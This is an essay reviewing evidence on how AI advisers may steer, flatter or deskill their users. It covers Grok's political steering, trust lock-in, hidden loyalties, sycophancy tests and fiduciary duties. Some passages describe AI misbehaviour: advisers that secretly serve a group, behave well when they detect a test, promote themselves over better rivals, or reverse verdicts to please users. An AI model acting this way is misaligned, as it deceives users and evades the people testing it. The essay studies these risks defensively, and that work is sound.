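The best-documented case of a developer steering a chatbot involves Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In May 2025, Grok began promoting claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said someone had bypassed its review process for changes to the system prompt, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). The company had also blamed an unauthorised change for a similar incident in February, and it published its prompts after the May incident, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). If xAI's account is right, one employee was able to change what a widely used chatbot said about race.

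xAI officially changed Grok's instructions that summer. In June, Grok said that right-wing violence in America tended to be deadlier than left-wing violence. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. By 6 July, xAI had told Grok to give "politically incorrect" answers. Grok soon praised Adolf Hitler, and xAI apologised and temporarily withdrew the instruction. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had also told Grok to assume that some information from the media was biased.

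The *New York Times* put 41 political questions to Grok using the different prompts. By 11 July the updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions and to the left on about a third, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A business version without these instructions gave much more neutral answers, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. This is good evidence that the instructions caused much of the slant. The answers that moved left suggest that prompts give an owner only rough control.

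Musk had openly said he wanted Grok's answers to change, and xAI says its aim is political neutrality. The record shows deliberate steering but not an intent to deceive, because a person can mislead people while sincerely correcting what they see as bias.

In another case, a chatbot may have consulted its owner's views without anyone planning it. Grok 4, released in July 2025, sometimes searched for Musk's opinion before giving its own, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025). Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the model, reasoning that it had no opinions of its own, looked up what xAI or Musk might have said. It apparently had no instruction to do so.

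xAI also runs Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by AI. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared its biographies of 1,614 American politicians with Wikipedia's. About nine in ten Republicans' biographies read as if a more conservative author had written them, but only about half of Democrats' did. This looks like favouritism towards Republicans. However, among politicians with voting records in Congress, Koch and Posztos found that Grokipedia's tone followed the politician's own ideology about twice as steeply as Wikipedia's, moving the most liberal politicians' biographies to the left.

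Republicans in races where Musk's campaign group had spent money got no detectable extra help, but the comparison included only 27 of them and could have missed a modest effect. Other AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times by March 2026, so any slant could reach people who never use xAI's products.

Advertising gives companies a more ordinary reason to steer users, since AI is expensive to run and adverts would help pay for it. Salvi and colleagues report that major companies are experimenting with sponsored content in AI conversations, after earlier describing chat advertising as "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort". The researchers' experiment suggests that placing an advert among a chatbot's recommendations has little effect compared with paying to change what the chatbot says about them. It doesn't show that any company sells such changes.

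The *New York Times*, Timoneda, and Koch and Posztos all measured what the AI wrote, so none of these cases shows how much users' beliefs changed.

### How a tool keeps trust it does not deserve

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* points out that nobody can master every subject, so people have to rely on sources they can't fully check. Normally they can drop a source when a better one appears. Trust lock-in happens when they rely on the old source to tell them which one is better.

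Suppose a ministry adopts an assistant to check claims in the news. The assistant does well on claims that officials can verify, so they begin to trust it on claims they can't. Other ministries adopt it because this one has. A more accurate rival then appears, and the officials ask their assistant whether to switch. It praises itself, or calls the rival's answers errors where they differ from its own. The officials keep the assistant they have, and the rival loses the users and income it needed to improve, which makes it harder for the rival to compete the next year.

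Forethought suggests manipulation could begin when someone with an agenda builds a tool and presents it as neutral or, perhaps more likely, when a mediocre tool arrives first and recommends itself for commercial reasons. Even an assistant that wasn't designed to promote itself could underrate a rival that had avoided its mistakes, because models tend to overlook errors they would make themselves.

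Modest self-promotion by an AI advice tool can have a large effect over time. In an invented example, 30 per cent of a tool's remaining users consider a better rival each year, and all of them switch if they get honest advice. After five years, 17 per cent of the original users are left. If the tool instead talks two-thirds of those considering the rival out of switching each year, 59 per cent are left.

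Users can escape manipulation if they have an independent way to compare the tools. Forecasters have track records that anyone can score, so people would be unlikely to keep trusting a bad one. Forethought is more worried about tools that label claims as misinformation, because users may judge accuracy by the tool's own labels.

### Hidden loyalties

An adviser has a hidden loyalty if it secretly serves a particular person or group while appearing to serve its users. It might give excellent advice on nearly everything and slant its answers only when that person or group's interests are at stake. None of the cases above fits this definition. xAI's prompts, for example, applied to everyone's conversations, and the results were easy to notice.

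A hidden loyalty would be much harder to find than a general slant. Tests that sample ordinary questions would mostly miss it, as in the example of the adviser that lies one time in a hundred. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave well. And if developers used a disloyal system to help train or test its successor, the successor might end up with the same loyalty.

Manipulation would be especially dangerous in an AI tool that advises governments. Someone who wants to sway an election has to influence thousands of voters, but misleading a few ministers could be enough to start a war or get emergency powers handed over.

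### Reasons to expect little manipulation

People took part in the persuasion experiments for money, and most voters don't spend nine minutes discussing policy with a chatbot. David Rand, a senior author on both the British and the election studies, says that getting people to engage is hard, according to Waldron. Vargiu and Nai add that in real life people hear competing messages and can ignore a source. Most of the measured effect also faded within a month.

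This objection is strong against the idea that campaign chatbots will swing elections, but weaker against the idea that advisers people already use could do so. If a campaign's chatbot moves opinions by 10 points but only one voter in a hundred talks to it, the average voter moves by 0.1 points. If half of all voters consult an everyday assistant that moves its users by one point, the average voter moves by 0.5 points. The assistant can also repeat the message before the first effect fades.

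Rival tools and outside observers can expose bias. Users, journalists and researchers noticed the changes to Grok quickly, partly because they could compare it with other chatbots. Assistants also don't tailor every answer to the user. In Timoneda's experiment, five of the six assistants gave firm answers on climate change and Nazism no matter who was asking.

Exposing a tool's attempts to steer its users works best when the steering is crude. Timoneda compared two versions of Grok and found that the newer one no longer accommodated liberal users on abortion but still accommodated conservatives. A tester who didn't state a political identity could have missed the change.

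Users might also turn against a company whose tool manipulated them, which would give companies a reason not to do it. xAI did withdraw some of its changes after public criticism. But when readers in Salvi and colleagues' experiment learned that the chatbot had been promoting particular books, the share who preferred to keep their book fell by only about 5 percentage points. They might have reacted more strongly to bad medical or political advice, and the experiment didn't measure whether they would use the chatbot again.

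Sceptics are probably right that a brief conversation with an openly partisan chatbot changes few votes. There is much less evidence about the influence of an assistant that someone has relied on for a year, the case that matters most for trust.

### Experiments on people who already trust the tool

Researchers could give several thousand volunteers an assistant for six months. The volunteers would agree in advance that it might sometimes steer them on harmless choices, such as which of several equally good charities to support. The researchers would randomly vary when the steering began. If steering that began in the sixth month worked much better than steering that began in the first, trust would be making users easier to steer. If users noticed and stopped listening, that would support the sceptics.

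The researchers could use the same volunteers to test trust lock-in. Halfway through the study, they would offer everyone a more accurate assistant. Some people would hear about it from the assistant they already used, and others from an independent report of both tools' accuracy. The difference in switching rates between the two groups would measure how well a tool's own advice can keep users from moving to a competitor.

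Researchers could use real changes to chatbots to study their effects on political beliefs. They would survey the same users of several assistants every month, then compare their opinions before and after one company changed its system prompt. To detect a two-point shift on a 100-point scale, they would need about 3,500 people in each group if opinions had a standard deviation of 30 points. Surveying the same people repeatedly would reduce that number. The surveys would have to start before the change, because researchers could not reconstruct users' earlier opinions afterward.

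The closest test for leaders would be a policy exercise in which experienced officials use an AI adviser with a hidden aim, some working alone with it and others with their usual staff. If the staff caught most of the bad advice, ordinary institutions would already offer considerable protection, at least while leaders kept their staff.

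## Whether dependence weakens human judgment

An official can catch an AI adviser's mistake only if she can still judge the question herself and is willing to overrule the adviser. Regular use of AI might weaken both her ability and her willingness, even if the tool is honest and nobody is trying to manipulate her.

### Three kinds of dependence

People who worry about dependence on AI often conflate three things. The first and mildest is thinking less about a task. An official who uses a spreadsheet does less arithmetic, and can spend the time asking whether the budget makes sense. The second is losing a skill over time, or never learning it because a machine always did the work. The third is losing the ability or will to disagree with the tool.

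People who rely on AI can lose the skill to do a task, the ability to spot a wrong answer, or the willingness to reject one, and each loss can happen without the others. An economist who has forgotten long division can still see that a total is absurd. A diplomat who knows a region well may approve an AI briefing she thinks is wrong, because she would have to defend overruling it and nobody would blame her for following it.

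Of the kinds of dependence, losing the ability or will to disagree probably widens the power–wisdom gap most, because flattery, shared errors and hidden aims all do more damage when users accept whatever the tool tells them. The milder kinds may lead to this one, since people who think less about a task get less practice at it and so become worse at spotting mistakes. But each step needs its own evidence, because an experiment in which people think less about a task doesn't show that they have lost a skill, and people who have lost a skill may still object when something looks wrong.

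### How the loss can stay hidden

If people never reject a correct answer, the share of final decisions that are wrong is

the AI's error rate × the share of its errors that people miss

Suppose a ministry uses an AI system that is right 90 per cent of the time on familiar cases, and its staff catch half the errors. If the ministry switches to a system that is right 95 per cent of the time and the staff stop checking, the final error rate on those cases stays at 5 per cent. But suppose either system is right only 60 per cent of the time on unfamiliar cases, such as a new kind of weapon or a pandemic. The final error rate on those cases would be 40 per cent without checking, compared with 20 per cent if staff still caught half the errors.

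| AI system and staff | Final errors on familiar cases | Final errors on unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time, staff catch half its errors | 5% | 20% |
| Right 95% of the time, staff catch none | 5% | 40% |

The ministry's records would hardly show the difference. If one case in a hundred is unfamiliar, the overall error rate rises from 5.15 to 5.35 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that rise, the ministry would need to check about 195,000 cases from before the switch and as many from after it. It could find the problem much faster by planting 20 errors in the AI's answers. The staff would have caught about ten before the switch and would catch none after it.

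The example ignores the fact that staff sometimes reject correct answers, which means more checking is not always better. It also assumes the new system is no better than the old one on unfamiliar cases. If the new system were right on 95 per cent of those too, the final error rate on them would fall from 20 to 5 per cent, and the ministry would be better off even though its staff had stopped checking.

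### How readily people accept wrong answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) measured how many of an AI system's errors people miss. They distinguish cognitive offloading, where people hand over part of a task but keep thinking critically, from cognitive surrender, where people adopt the AI's answer as their own with little scrutiny.

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, 359 people tried to solve seven puzzles that have tempting wrong answers. In a classic puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10. About two-thirds of the participants could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a confident explanation.

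Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93 per cent of its right answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones. People without the chatbot solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. People who had it solved 71.0 per cent when its answer was right and 31.5 per cent when its answer was wrong.

The chatbot misled people less than the figure of 80 per cent suggests, because many of them would have made the same tempting mistake alone. The fall from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure of the harm. Participants did slightly better overall with a chatbot that was wrong about half the time than with none. If they had used other chatbots the same way, any that was right more than about 36 per cent of the time would have helped them on average. Trusting the chatbot was therefore not a bad policy for people who found the puzzles hard, though it would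 be for an expert who rarely makes mistakes.

More worryingly, the chatbot made people more confident. People who had it rated their confidence at 77 per cent on average, compared with 65 per cent for those without it, and those who got more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

In another experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they were right. These participants rejected 42 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent for the others, so people can become more careful when they have a reason to and can see how well the AI is doing. A minister has good reason to be right about a treaty but may wait ten years to learn whether the decision was correct. Leaders in a crisis are also short of time. Participants given 30 seconds per puzzle overrode a wrong answer and found the right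 one 6 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent across all three experiments.

These experiments each lasted a single session, so they can't show whether using AI makes people less willing to disagree with it. Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to accept its wrong answers, but they may have been less critical before they used it.

### Whether experts lose skills they already have

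The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. AI can highlight possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced such a system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, explains that the study included only colonoscopies the doctors performed without AI, in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after.

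Before the system arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 unassisted procedures. Afterwards they found one in 22.4 per cent of 648, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). But nobody randomly assigned the patients or doctors, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or something else may have changed with the season.

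A later trial in Norway found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The team counted the procedures in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

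| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group's results differed significantly between the first and last phases. Six of the 13 doctors found fewer growths at the end than at the start, five found more, and two found about the same number.

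Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured how they did without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. In a smaller study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared the later work of six doctors and concluded that those who had trained with AI did better.

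A temporary loss of skill would still matter for AI advice tools, because officials who use them every day are more like the Polish doctors than the Norwegian ones. In a crisis, they would have to judge without AI, or notice that its advice was wrong, while still used to its help. They would not have time for the months of practice it might take to regain the skill.

### Whether learners fail to gain skills

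For someone early in a career, the greater danger is never acquiring a skill. In an experiment with about a thousand high-school students in Turkey, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some of the students a maths tutor built on GPT-4. Fan (2026) reports in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that these students did 48 per cent better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17 per cent worse on a later exam that everyone took without AI.

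Another group had a version of the same tutor that gave hints instead of solutions. They did 127 per cent better on the practice problems, but on the exam they did not differ detectably from students who had never had AI. The hints therefore seem to have prevented most of the harm, although a small loss could have escaped detection. A teacher who looked only at the practice results would have thought both tutors worked well.

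Adults can have the same problem. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a software library that was new to them. Half could use an assistant built on GPT-4o. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. According to InfoQ (2026), the AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the others averaged 67 per cent. The AI group did not complete the tasks significantly faster.

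The largest difference was on questions about finding and fixing errors, the skill people need to check an AI's work. The programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned by fixing those errors.

The programmers' quiz scores seem to have depended heavily on what they asked the assistant for. Four who had it write all the code averaged 39 per cent, while seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65 per cent. Two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86 per cent. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so the keener ones may simply have asked better questions. The experiment also lasted about an hour, and nobody needed the library for their job.

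The best evidence from ordinary life comes from an online maths platform. Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) compared text-only practice problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with problems that include graphs, which were harder to enter. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the text problems than on the graph problems, and did relatively worse on them in supervised tests. Fan adds that scores rose in unsupervised tests. This is the pattern to expect if AI hides a loss of skill, although researchers could not directly observe which students had used a chatbot.

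### How little research can test cause and effect

Most research on AI and learning can't show whether AI caused the results. For the Stanford AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), Walker, Fesler and colleagues reviewed a collection of 1,686 papers. By the end of June 2026, they had found only 52 that met their standard for strong causal evidence. Many of the others weren't designed to test cause and effect, but even among the 201 recent papers that used a randomised trial or a similar design, only 32 met the standard.

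Walker and colleagues conclude that students are more likely to learn when they use AI to understand something than when they have it produce work for them, although neither use helps consistently. Some American studies found gains that lasted from three days to a week. None of the 52 papers shows whether the gains last much longer.

Summaries of weaker studies can mislead. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit of 39 papers that each combined the results of many studies of AI in education. All 39 reached positive conclusions, but the audit found serious flaws in this research.

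The economist David Deming (2026), in *The education of an AI skeptic*, is more hopeful than Walker and colleagues. He read 75 studies, mostly randomised trials, and found better results than he had expected: 49 were broadly positive, 16 were mixed or null and 10 were negative. To check whether researchers might have hidden unfavourable results, he looked at the 14 studies whose authors had definitely published their plans in advance. Nine were positive, almost the same proportion as in the whole set.

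A count like this mostly reflects which tools researchers chose to test, and many of those were tutors designed to teach. Deming himself thinks that students usually encounter AI in the worst way, either without guidance or under a ban that nobody enforces. In one Brown University course that supposedly banned AI, students averaged 96 per cent on a take-home exam and 49 per cent on the supervised final. An official with a deadline and a general-purpose chatbot is probably more like those students at home than like a student with a carefully designed tutor.

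### Moral and political judgment

Most of this evidence concerns skills such as finding growths or solving equations, where researchers can check the answers. The philosopher Shannon Vallor argued in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015) that people could lose moral skills too. She thought people learn to judge well much as they learn a craft, through practice in noticing what matters in a situation, deciding how to respond and living with the result. Machines could take away chances to practice, for example if robots looked after the sick or weapons made decisions that soldiers used to make. Vallor also thought that technology could strengthen moral skills if people designed it to.

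Dependence on AI may weaken moral and political judgment more than technical skill. A programmer can see when code crashes, but a minister who has overlooked the people harmed by a policy may never find out, so no one would notice the minister's judgment fading. People also work out what they believe partly by drafting arguments, so a politician who has AI write every speech may be able to defend a position fluently without ever having decided whether it is right.

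But moral judgment may last longer, because people also practise it outside their jobs. A doctor looks for bowel growths only at work, while everyone has to be fair to colleagues and settle quarrels at home. Someone who lets AI draft their policy papers could still get plenty of moral practice elsewhere. That practice may not help much with questions such as how much risk of nuclear war to accept, which few people ever face.

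In *Who's in Charge?*, the largest study of how people hand over such judgments, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave someone with false beliefs, or in which someone handed the AI either moral judgments or decisions and actions involving their values. In some, Claude called a user's partner or relative "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship. In others, it wrote romantic messages that users seemed to send word for word. Some users later regretted sending them, and a recurring complaint was "it wasn't me".

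Severe cases of each of the three types were rare, occurring in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Moderate or severe cases of any type occurred in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5 per cent of those about society and culture, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software. The experiments on programmers may therefore miss the areas where people rely on AI most.

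Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because a conversation rarely shows what a person values or does next. They found signs that people had acted on false beliefs or sent messages they regretted, but none that anyone's moral judgment had changed. Such signs would be hard to find because a person whose values had shifted would probably not complain about it. The researchers also saw each conversation in isolation, so they could not tell whether anyone was becoming less able to decide alone. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. This could mean that people were growing more dependent, or that different people were leaving ratings.

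One experiment suggests that AI can help people build a skill close to moral judgment. Fan reports that Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 968 people practise responding to others with empathy. The AI assessed and guided their responses rather than writing them, and they improved by 0.98 standard deviations, a large effect. Knowing how to express empathy is different from knowing what is right, and a manipulative person could use the same skill. But the result fits Vallor's view that technology can strengthen moral skills when people still do the practice themselves.

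### The case for letting some skills go

People have worried about new aids to thought for more than two thousand years. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story in which the god Theuth offers writing to the Egyptian king Thamus. Thamus replies that writing will make people forgetful, because they will rely on marks outside themselves, and that they will seem wise without being wise. He was probably right about memory, since few people today can recite an epic poem. But writing also let people compare arguments, check records and build on the work of strangers, and hardly anyone would now give it up for a better memory.

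Sharma and colleagues point out that someone who uses GPS may forget how to steer by the stars without becoming less able to see the world accurately or act on their values. Losing a skill is fairly safe if the tool will be available when people need it, they would notice if it failed, and somebody still has the skill in case it does. GPS navigation mostly meets these conditions, because a driver who arrives in the wrong town will notice. Relying on advice about whether to sign a treaty does not, because the people who would have to notice bad advice are the same people who can no longer judge the treaty well.

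Earlier tools also left the harder thinking to people. Calculators took over arithmetic, so schools could spend more time on what to calculate and why. Fan points out that students now hand much of the harder work to AI as well. In Anthropic's analysis of 574,740 student conversations with Claude, the tasks students delegated most were creating something new (39.8 per cent) and analysing (30.2 per cent). These figures don't show that students learned less, and some students may have gone on to harder work. But the comparison with writing and calculators is reassuring only if there is still harder thinking left for people and they do it.

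A stronger argument against worrying is that AI keeps improving. Most of these experiments used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which make many mistakes that current models don't. When an AI system is right 90 per cent of the time, staff who catch half its errors prevent five mistakes in every hundred decisions. When it is right 99 per cent of the time, they prevent one in every two hundred, and may do more harm than good if they also reject correct answers. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better judge can be the best choice. The cardiologist was wise to defer to a junior colleague, partly because she had first considered whether his expertise applied to her patient.

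This argument is weaker for conflicts over values and for unprecedented situations, where people can't check an AI system's record. Even a very accurate adviser needs someone to tell it what to aim for. If people lost the ability to disagree with it about aims, they couldn't find out whether its values matched theirs.

AI that explains its answers could help people keep that ability. In an experiment by Contractor and Reyes (2026), access to an AI assistant raised people's scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain ideas. People who had used it to write text lost their gains when they no longer had it. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so this doesn't prove that explanations caused the gain, but it is consistent with what Shen and Tamkin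 saw among programmers. Deming advises people to do their own thinking first and then use AI as a tutor and critic.

### A study that would follow people for years

AI companies have records of millions of conversations but don't know what their users can do alone. Experimenters test this, but usually only for a few weeks at most. Fan proposes linking people's AI usage records, with their consent, to tests they take without AI. Researchers would also randomly vary whether the AI gave people answers, hints or feedback on their own attempts.

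To study the judgment of people in power, researchers could recruit junior officials and follow them for five years. One group would have an AI assistant that answered their questions directly, a second would have one that asked for their own view first and then criticised it, and a third would work without AI. With about 560 people in each group, researchers could detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations even if 30 per cent dropped out. Keeping the third group away from AI would be hard. In Shen and Tamkin's early trials, between a quarter and a third of programmers used AI after being told not to. The researchers would therefore need to monitor work computers, but they could still compare the first two groups if the third broke the rules.

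Every year, the officials would take tests designed to separate the three kinds of dependence:

- To measure how much thinking they did, researchers would record how long they worked on a problem before consulting the assistant, and what they asked it for.
- To measure skill, they would give the officials new problems to solve without AI.
- To measure the ability to disagree, they would plant errors in the assistant's answers, on both familiar and unfamiliar subjects, and count how many the officials caught.
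- To measure the will to disagree, they would plant errors about facts that each official had already shown they knew, and see whether the official overruled the assistant in a memo to a superior.

Moral and political judgment would need different tests, because researchers can't simply mark the answers right or wrong. They could give officials an AI memo that recommended a policy without mentioning a group the policy would badly hurt, and record who noticed the omission. They could also ask officials to argue for a decision on a hard dilemma, then have judges score the reasoning without knowing which study group each official was in. Finally, they would take the assistants away for three months and repeat all the tests to see whether any lost skill came back.

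If officials with the direct assistant did worse alone but caught as many planted errors as everyone else, they would have lost skills they could probably do without. If they missed more errors, especially on unfamiliar subjects, dependence would be weakening their judgment even if their everyday work had improved. And if officials whose assistant criticised their views became better at catching errors than those without AI, the harm would come from the tools' design, and developers could avoid much of it.

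## Whether to build these tools early, and with what safeguards

People who take all these dangers seriously still disagree about what to do. Some want careful people to build good advice tools now and spread them widely. Others would hold off, especially on AI whose judgments nobody can check.

### The case for going first

Forethought argues in *AI for AI for Epistemics* that some tool will be the first to win people's trust, whoever builds it. Trust lock-in could then keep people from switching to better tools. Forethought sees no clear reason to think that starting earlier makes lock-in worse, and it would be unfortunate if the people most worried about lock-in let others build the first trusted tool.

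Responsible organisations also have an advantage that may not last. Building a good tool for tracking misinformation currently takes editorial judgment and expert knowledge, which they tend to have more of. Once AI does most of the development, builders will mainly need computing power, which irresponsible organisations can buy just as easily.

The argument for building early depends on how good the early tools are. Suppose that if careful builders stay out, the winning tool has a 30 per cent chance of deserving trust. If they compete, they have a 40 per cent chance of winning, and their tool has a 60 per cent chance of deserving trust. Competing then raises the overall chance of a trustworthy winner to 42 per cent. But if haste cuts their own tool's chance to 30 per cent, competing makes no difference, and below 30 per cent it makes a trustworthy winner less likely. Mediocre tools built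 by well-meaning people can also cause lock-in.

The case for starting early is therefore strongest for forecasting, where a track record would expose a bad tool, and weakest for AI that works on philosophical and conceptual questions. Forethought itself worries that people may adopt such AI before anyone can tell whether it helps. Some preparation, such as recording how experts reach difficult decisions, carries little risk either way. The recording takes about as long however fast AI improves, so there is good reason to begin now.

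### Smart but not wise

*Tentatively against making AIs ‘wise’*, another prize-winning entry in Cotton-Barratt's competition, defines wisdom as the ability to form good views on important topics by intuition. The essay compares this ability to the network in AlphaGo, the Go-playing AI, that picked out promising moves at a glance. A separate search worked through how the game might continue. The network produced a list of favoured moves but no explanation for them. Likewise, if an AI adviser had a strong intuition against a treaty, a leader would have to take that intuition on faith, because any reasons the adviser gave might have been made up afterwards.

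The essay favors AI that resembles the philosopher Peter Singer, who works out step by step what common moral intuitions imply, over AI that resembles the Dalai Lama, whose insights are harder to check. People would supply the moral intuitions and make the final judgments, at least until they had very good reason to trust AI with more.

Leong commented that his position was "the exact opposite". He thinks making AI more capable without making it wiser mostly helps reckless people, who gain resources by racing ahead while responsible people are still working out how to act well. Wise AI advisers, in his view, could help responsible people plan, cooperate and persuade the reckless without manipulating them.

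The two sides disagree partly about what "wisdom" means. Leong counts good strategy and cooperation as wisdom, while the essay reserves the term for intuition. An adviser that reasons step by step and admits what it doesn't know would suit both sides. They still disagree about whether AI should offer judgments that people can't check.

Checking an AI's reasoning may be harder than the essay suggests. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* points out that the reasoning AI systems write down can be a plausible story for an answer they would have given anyway. An AI might therefore seem to reach its answer by explicit argument, like Singer, when it actually got there some other way, like the Dalai Lama. Long arguments are also fragile. If an argument has 20 premises and each is independently 97 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only 54 per cent.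 Somebody still needs the judgment to notice when careful reasoning has reached an absurd conclusion, and people who depend on AI may lose that judgment.

Leong's alternative requires a way to train AI to be wise without training much else. He concedes that OpenAI's o1, a model that does better by reasoning for longer, makes it less likely that wise AI could be built with less capability than an intelligence explosion would require. For now, governments are safer with advice that can be checked, because someone might find a mistake before they act on it.

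### Whether better judgment needs stronger AI

A reader of *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* feared that good judgment might require AI that is much more capable in general. If so, people working on judgment might build such AI before anyone knows how to keep it safe.

In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (2026), Wei Dai suggests that AI with better strategic judgment might recognise that it is too dangerous for AI systems to keep improving themselves, and help people arrange a pause. Dai thinks strategy may be easier to teach than philosophy, because the goal is clearer and AI can build on simpler kinds of strategy. But Dai also describes a similar risk, that better strategy would help an AI take over if its goals conflicted with people's.

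Goldhaber replied that strategic skill will mostly improve along with AI's general ability, but that advice different groups can trust also requires checking, auditing and new institutions, which he does not expect to appear by default. This distinction suggests there is a reasonable case for waiting before deliberately training AI to be a better strategist, but not for waiting to develop tests and audits. Delaying those would only leave people less prepared for the stronger AI that companies are building anyway.

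Another commenter on Dai's essay doubted that the problem is a lack of advice, since plenty of people already think building superintelligence now is a bad idea but can't coordinate to stop it.

### Tests of honesty and calibration

Forethought proposes regularly publishing test results for the major AI systems. In a flip test, researchers give an adviser two versions of a scenario that differ only in who holds a position. The adviser is biased if it rates a plan more highly when the plan comes from its own developer than when it comes from a rival. Researchers can test for sycophancy by changing the user's opinion instead.

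To test calibration, researchers compare an adviser's probabilities with what happens. The scoring rule must make honesty the best policy, and the Brier score does. If an adviser's real estimate is *p* but it reports *q*, its expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

Lower scores are better, and the adviser controls only the second term, which is zero when it reports its real estimate. An adviser that gives a minister's plan a 60 per cent chance of success but says 90 per cent to please her worsens its expected score by 0.09. Calibration is not enough, because an adviser that answered every question with the historical average could be well calibrated and tell the minister nothing new.

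These tests address flattery and bias introduced by developers. Outsiders used similar comparisons to find political slants in Grok, which is some evidence that the tests work. But no scoring rule can grade answers about values, and models sometimes recognise a test. Developers can also train their models to pass a published test without making them more honest. Forethought suggests varying the tests to prevent this, although that makes results harder to compare from year to year.

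*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* would add minimum standards of competence in each field before wide release, with experts supervising the tests. It would also have AI advisers state what would prove their conclusions wrong. These measures would take a lot of experts' time and delay useful tools, but the paper describes the honesty of current models as "somewhat limited and brittle", so testing could reveal real faults.

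### Detecting harmful sycophancy

Software could also warn users when an answer is sycophantic. In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models whether everyday choices, such as cleaning up after pets, were good or bad. When a model gave the same verdict at least 80 per cent of the time, the researchers began new conversations in which the user preferred the opposite verdict. The models reversed their verdicts between 5 and 56 per cent of the time, and more capable models did so less often.

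The researchers then trained detectors to recognise the reversed verdicts from the answer's text alone. The best detector ranked a sycophantic answer above a non-sycophantic one about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Detectors did worse on unfamiliar model families, and hardly better than chance on GPT-5.6-Luna.

Such a detector would raise too many false alarms. Suppose it catches 65 per cent of sycophantic answers and wrongly flags 35 per cent of other answers. If 5 per cent of answers are sycophantic, only about 9 per cent of its warnings will be correct, and users will soon ignore them.

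The method that Jiang and colleagues used to find the reversals looks more useful than the detectors. An official can ask a question neutrally, then ask it again in new conversations, claiming to favour a different option each time. If the verdict follows her stated preference, she should discount it. This takes a few minutes and a little computing power. She would still miss praise that leaves the verdict unchanged, and mistakes the adviser makes no matter who asks. A changed verdict also isn't always flattery, since someone's preference can be a good reason to recommend a different school or job.

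### A duty of loyalty

Lawyers, doctors and trustees owe their clients a fiduciary duty, which means they must not put their own interests first. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, points out that chatbots owe their users no such duty, so one could favour an advertiser without the user knowing. Erickson would require chatbots to disclose conflicts of interest. For example, a chatbot asked about small-business loans would have to disclose if payday lenders had funded the company behind it.

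Disclosure may do little by itself, since "Sponsored" labels had no clear effect in Salvi and colleagues' e-book experiment. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, asks developers to do more than disclose a conflict of interest. They would have to remove it if they could, otherwise keep it from influencing their decisions, and stop the activity if they could do neither. For example, a developer would separate the staff responsible for keeping users engaged from those who design the adviser's behaviour, let independent reviewers examine its training, and record the reasons for decisions that affect users.

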